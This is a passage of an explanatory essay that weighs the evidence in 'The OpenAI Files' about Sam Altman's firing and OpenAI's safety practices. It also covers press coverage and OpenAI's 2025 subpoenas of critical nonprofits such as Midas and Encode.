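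Murati and Sutskever also aren't independent witnesses. Sutskever said "most or all" of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and that he "fully believed" what she told him. The memo named several other people who could have confirmed or denied its stories, but he didn't talk to them because, he said, "it didn't occur to me". He did have some evidence of his own. He said Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

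The memo went to the directors who fired Altman, and The New Yorker later reported on its contents, so Murati's evidence has reached the public by several routes. The Files also include a December 2023 Washington Post article in which unnamed senior employees called Altman psychologically abusive. Readers can't tell whether those employees were new witnesses or the same ones.

Several of Altman's critics have since become his competitors. Murati runs Thinking Machines Lab and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. Dario Amodei, whose private notes The New Yorker also used, left OpenAI in 2020 and runs Anthropic. Sutskever said that after the firing, the remaining directors briefly discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI.

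Murati and Sutskever made their complaints while they still worked at OpenAI, before either had a rival company to promote, so their later rivalry is a weak reason to dismiss their evidence. Sutskever also had at least as much to lose as to gain by damaging OpenAI's chief executive. He told the court that his stake in the company was worth about $7 billion, and he said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

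Farrow and Marantz wrote that neither Sutskever's memos nor Amodei's notes contain "a smoking gun". The documents describe many small deceptions, such as offering the same job to two people, each of which someone might shrug off on its own. Looking at them together is a reasonable way to judge a colleague's character, but a poor basis for saying that Altman told any particular lie. The press release for the Files was much less careful about this than the magazine article.

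### The evidence in Altman's favour

After Altman returned, OpenAI's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, examined 30,000 documents, and found "a breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI said in its summary of the review that the directors had acted within their discretion, that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and that concerns about product safety had not led to the firing.

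This is real evidence for Altman, and it fits his account of a relationship that had broken down. But it doesn't contradict Toner, who complained that Altman gave the board bad information about safety procedures. A director can object to that without thinking a product is dangerous.

The bigger problem is that the public has only OpenAI's summary of the review. The New Yorker reported that directors received the findings in oral briefings. Some directors told the magazine that doubts about the review might create "a need for another investigation", which the Files had already demanded. Sutskever confirmed that investigators had interviewed him. He said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the directors who oversaw the review, but was too far removed to judge the review's integrity.

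Nearly all of OpenAI's employees, including Murati and Sutskever, also signed a letter in November 2023 threatening to leave unless Altman came back. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that employees distrusted him. But most of them could not have known what Altman had told the directors, who refused to explain themselves, and their equity depended on the company's survival.

### Safety testing and safety culture

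Most of the Files' claims about safety practices describe OpenAI as it was in 2024. One is that the company cut back safety testing to meet launch dates. The best-known example is GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024. That July, The Washington Post cited unnamed employees who said OpenAI had compressed the model's safety tests into a single week. OpenAI responded that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it had not cut corners.

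Both could be true, because a week may be enough for automated tests but far too little for experts looking for dangers nobody has thought of. Outsiders could not find out which tests, if any, OpenAI had skipped or shortened.

Leike's statement is stronger evidence, because he put his name to it and was describing his own work. He and Sutskever had led the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike also went to a competitor, joining Anthropic the same month, but Altman's reply makes it hard to dismiss the complaint as a rival's.

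In 2023 OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it later told The New Yorker that it got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's total was growing quickly and it had said it would spread the 20% over four years. But Murati reportedly told Leike that the commitment had never been realistic, which suggests that the different measures don't fully explain the shortfall. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for profitable work. It dissolved the team in 2024, though an OpenAI employee who posts as roon says that alignment research is still among the company's largest and best-supplied programmes.

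The Files also cite a June 2024 warning from OpenAI insiders about "a culture of recklessness and secrecy". That phrase is The New York Times' summary of what the insiders told it. Their open letter was milder and addressed AI companies in general. In it, they asked companies not to enforce contracts that stop staff from criticising them over risks, and not to retaliate against people who go public. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was important.

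OpenAI had already dropped its own exit terms by the time the letter came out, and the nonprofit's safety committee can now halt a release. In November 2026, the company let in outside assessors. Under the agreements described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each examine an agreed part of its work and publish their own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. If OpenAI again compressed a model's testing into a week, the assessors could notice, provided that testing was part of what they had agreed to examine.

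## How did the press and OpenAI respond?

Reporters mostly summarised the Files and did little to test their claims. On launch day, Hayden Field of The Verge described the site as a useful collection of stories that news outlets had already covered separately. She focused mostly on the charts and on how much OpenAI's executives and directors stood to gain from the company's success. TechCrunch's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ Push for Oversight in the Race to AGI* argued that if Altman is right that AGI is only years away, the public should have some influence over the people building it. NASCUS, an association of credit union regulators, reposted the article.

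Two days later, Fortune published *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025). Nolan focused on Altman and the colleagues who had doubted him, and said that much of the material was already public.

Some outlets made the Files sound newer than they were. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI files reveal profit shift, leadership concerns, and safety failures* called them a "new investigative report", and others wrote of internal or leaked documents. The Indian outlet Republic World used OpenAI's own ChatGPT to summarise the Files in *OpenAI Files Reveal Power Struggles, Investor Pressure, and Broken Promises* (2025). Creators AI and Aqel wrote in their newsletter that the Files accuse the company of breaking trust, not laws. That is mostly right, although the part on restructuring is largely about legal duties.

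Neither Field nor Nolan reported factual errors in the Files, but they don't seem to have looked for any, so this is weak evidence that there were none.

OpenAI said almost nothing. It declined to comment to The Verge, and its representatives did not respond to Nolan. It doesn't seem to have published a point-by-point reply since. OpenAI does sometimes answer its critics at length, as it did in its May letter to Bonta about the nonprofits' petition, but Bonta, unlike the Files, had power over the restructuring. Ignoring the Files was probably sensible public relations, since a rebuttal would have drawn attention to them. But OpenAI also passed up the chance to correct the makers' guesses about its structure and Altman's investments.

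### A knock at the door

After the Files came out, Midas worked with Encode (a small AI policy group) and others to organise an open letter asking OpenAI to be transparent about its restructuring. More than 10,000 people signed the letter.

Meanwhile, Musk was suing OpenAI to stop the restructuring, and OpenAI had filed counterclaims accusing him of harassing the company. Before a trial, each side can collect evidence in a stage called discovery. They can also send subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony, to people outside the case.

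OpenAI issued two 15-page subpoenas, one to Midas and one to Johnston personally. On the evening of 19 August 2025, a process server OpenAI had hired from Smoking Gun Investigations came to Johnston's door in Oklahoma. Johnston was travelling in California and learned of the visit when his roommate texted him. The subpoenas eventually reached him by email, Field reported.

Johnston told her that he wouldn't have minded a question about Musk's money. But OpenAI wanted the name of every donor to Midas, with amounts and dates, and every document or message Midas had about OpenAI's governance, structure or possible changes to them. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported this as a demand for all his communications with journalists, lawmakers and former employees. Johnston put it a little more carefully, writing that OpenAI had, "practically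 speaking", asked for a list of everyone Midas had talked to about the restructuring. The lawyers don't seem to have singled out journalists or lawmakers, but a request that broad would have covered communications with them anyway.

It would also have covered Johnston's confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees while he was compiling the Files, and private information about people who signed the open letter. OpenAI would have learned which former staff had helped its critics.

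At least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI said they had received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Field listed Midas, Encode, the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, the Future of Life Institute, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. The Tech Oversight Project had not reported receiving one by late October 2025, but its director, Haworth, accused OpenAI of "lawfare".

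Encode's case drew the most attention. A sheriff's deputy came to the home of its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at dinnertime. Among other things, OpenAI wanted all of Encode's documents and communications about SB 53, a California bill on AI transparency and whistleblowers. Encode supported the bill, and the legislature was still debating it. OpenAI also reportedly wanted documents from LASST about two other bills, one of which might have barred the company from becoming a for-profit. OpenAI had no obvious need for any of this to defend itself against Musk.

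### Kwon's defence and Johnston's reply

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas on X that October. thezvi reproduced his posts at length in *OpenAI #15* while disagreeing with almost everything in them. Kwon wrote that after Musk sued, several organisations "joined in and ran campaigns backing his opposition to OpenAI's restructure". He called some of them "suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project". He thought this raised fair questions about who was paying for the campaigns and whether anyone was coordinating them.

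He also said that requests for "all" documents are standard and that the two sides' lawyers then negotiate a narrower scope. He added that deputies often work part-time as process servers, and that the one who visited Calvin had called ahead. Groups with no relevant information, he said, could say so.

OpenAI had some reason to be suspicious. Musk had approached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about financing a takeover of OpenAI, according to court filings from August 2025 that Fortune (2026) described. Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta joined the bid. Musk had also given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, so asking that group about him was not far-fetched.

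The evidence against the smaller groups was much weaker. OpenAI suspected a link between Musk and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity because the coalition's chair lived in a house belonging to a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple who owned the house said they had named the company after their street, formerly Tesla Street, according to The Decoder. On a call with nonprofits that opposed the restructuring, an OpenAI representative suggested that the groups were "funded by our competitors" and asked them to "reveal themselves", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*.

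Johnston replied to Kwon that Midas had formed 19 months earlier and had never spoken to Musk or taken his money. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that Johnston added that Midas had said Musk ran xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison".

The date is the weakest part of this reply. Nineteen months before October 2025 is March 2024, just after Musk first sued OpenAI at the end of February. He dropped that case in June and in August filed the federal case that led to the subpoenas. Kwon's chronology is therefore roughly right, but it is weak evidence that Musk was behind Midas. Midas spent part of its first year campaigning against an AI coding startup, which a front group set up by Musk to attack OpenAI would have had little reason to do.

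Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later helped with the Not For Private Gain letter, made the most careful legal argument against Kwon. He accepted that the counterclaims gave OpenAI a right to ask outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment, as long as the requests were narrow and had some basis. But he argued that no one has a general right to know who funds their critics. Kwon had justified the Encode subpoena by pointing out that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk on one question. Page replied that Encode had stated its funding in that brief, and that Midas, Ekō and LASST had not filed one.

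O'Leary, the OpenAI lawyer, had framed the funding question more broadly, telling the San Francisco Standard that OpenAI wanted to know whether the groups' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors", The Decoder reported. Tallinn was one such backer of Midas, but his grant had nothing to do with Musk.

The San Francisco Foundation's experience also casts doubt on Kwon's suggestion that groups could simply say they had nothing relevant. Judith Bell, its chief impact officer, told Field that the foundation had met with OpenAI months before receiving the company's subpoena and explained that it had no relationship with Musk.

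### Critics inside the company, and the cost to Midas

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great", and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. He agreed with Kwon that Musk was out to get the company, but said OpenAI should not do "things that make us into a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He compared the episode to the 2024 dispute over exit agreements. OpenAI had accepted that it was wrong in that dispute and quickly changed course, whereas Kwon was now defending what the company had done.

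Steven Adler, a former employee, suspected that almost nobody at OpenAI knew about the subpoenas. The journalist Timothy Lee, who said he had never heard of a company behaving like this in 20 years of covering such cases, thought OpenAI might have hired very aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. It seems plausible to me that this explains why the requests were so broad, but it is a weaker excuse for the company now that a senior executive has called them routine.

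James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that small groups would face large legal bills whether they answered the subpoenas or fought them. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

Johnston found a lawyer too, but when he tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. This is his own account, and insurers are wary of anyone already involved in a lawsuit, so it doesn't show that OpenAI intended the result. But going without insurance is a serious problem for a watchdog that publishes criticism of rich companies.

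### Were the subpoenas about the Files?

Johnston received OpenAI's subpoena two months after the Files came out. He noted that the attorneys general were about to decide on the restructuring, and he thought OpenAI might have wanted to overwhelm Midas with paperwork during those weeks.

The Files alone probably don't explain the subpoenas. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Encode had received its subpoenas in early August. Encode had not helped publish the Files, while Tech Oversight, which had, apparently received no subpoena.

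The open letter is a more likely reason for the subpoenas. Encode and Midas both worked on it. OpenAI's lawyers named it in their requests to Encode, and Johnston said they had also made legal demands of Midas about it. But the letter doesn't explain all of the subpoenas. Page found that the subpoenaed groups he knew of had all campaigned against the restructuring. This fits Johnston's suspicion of intimidation, but it also fits Kwon's explanation, since Kwon said their opposition had made OpenAI curious about them.

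### How the subpoenas ended

The court was losing patience with OpenAI's discovery requests by the time the process server reached Johnston's home. A judge who had allowed OpenAI to look into Musk's takeover plans said in August that the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" OpenAI sought. Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that a federal magistrate judge blocked further discovery on 29 August about Musk's $97.4 billion bid and any role Meta had played in it, at least for the time being. This was good news for the nonprofits, but it was not a ruling on their own subpoenas, and there doesn't seem to be a public ruling on those.

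The demands seem to have petered out. Lawyers told Johnston that the requests were unreasonable and that he didn't have to produce everything, and as of October he hadn't. Calvin said that Encode sent OpenAI a written objection and never heard back. Kwon recalled civil exchanges in which Encode's counsel told OpenAI's lawyers that some of the documents didn't exist and refused other requests. He acknowledged that most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered, and wrote that discovery had closed and the matter was over.

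OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any evidence that Musk funded or directed Midas, but it has kept up its broader accusations against him. In April 2026, Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for possible "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). On a web page about the dispute, OpenAI also refers to reports of a smear campaign by Musk "and his intermediaries". Musk lost his lawsuit in May.

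### Later use of the Files

The subpoenas may have brought the Files new readers. Page listed the site first among the campaigns involved, and thezvi joked that it would be a shame if people shared the links.

The subpoenas also drew attention away from the Files and the restructuring. Bell complained to Field that people were getting "a story about the subpoenas" when the real issue was the restructuring, and later coverage of Johnston supports this. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics*, the chapter on the Files lasts about seven minutes, while the two on the subpoena last almost seventeen. Landymore's article about a later Johnston interview doesn't mention the Files. In 2026, Chronicle of Philanthropy listed the subpoenas among the reasons that many nonprofit leaders are uneasy about the OpenAI Foundation.

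Campaigners still use the Files as a reference. Not For Private Gain, for example, cites them on Altman's investments. The attorneys general, however, did not mention the Files in their settlement documents.

Johnston and his partners may not have updated *The OpenAI Files* since publishing it. An undated copy of the site gives 18 June 2025 as both the publication date and the date of the last update, before the restructuring closed and before anyone testified in Musk's case. Gerrit De Vynck, a Washington Post reporter, told PBS that the trial had produced detailed information about the personal investments of people like Altman. Johnston and his partners had to guess at those investments in June 2025, so the trial record is now a better starting point for checking their chart of Altman's portfolio.
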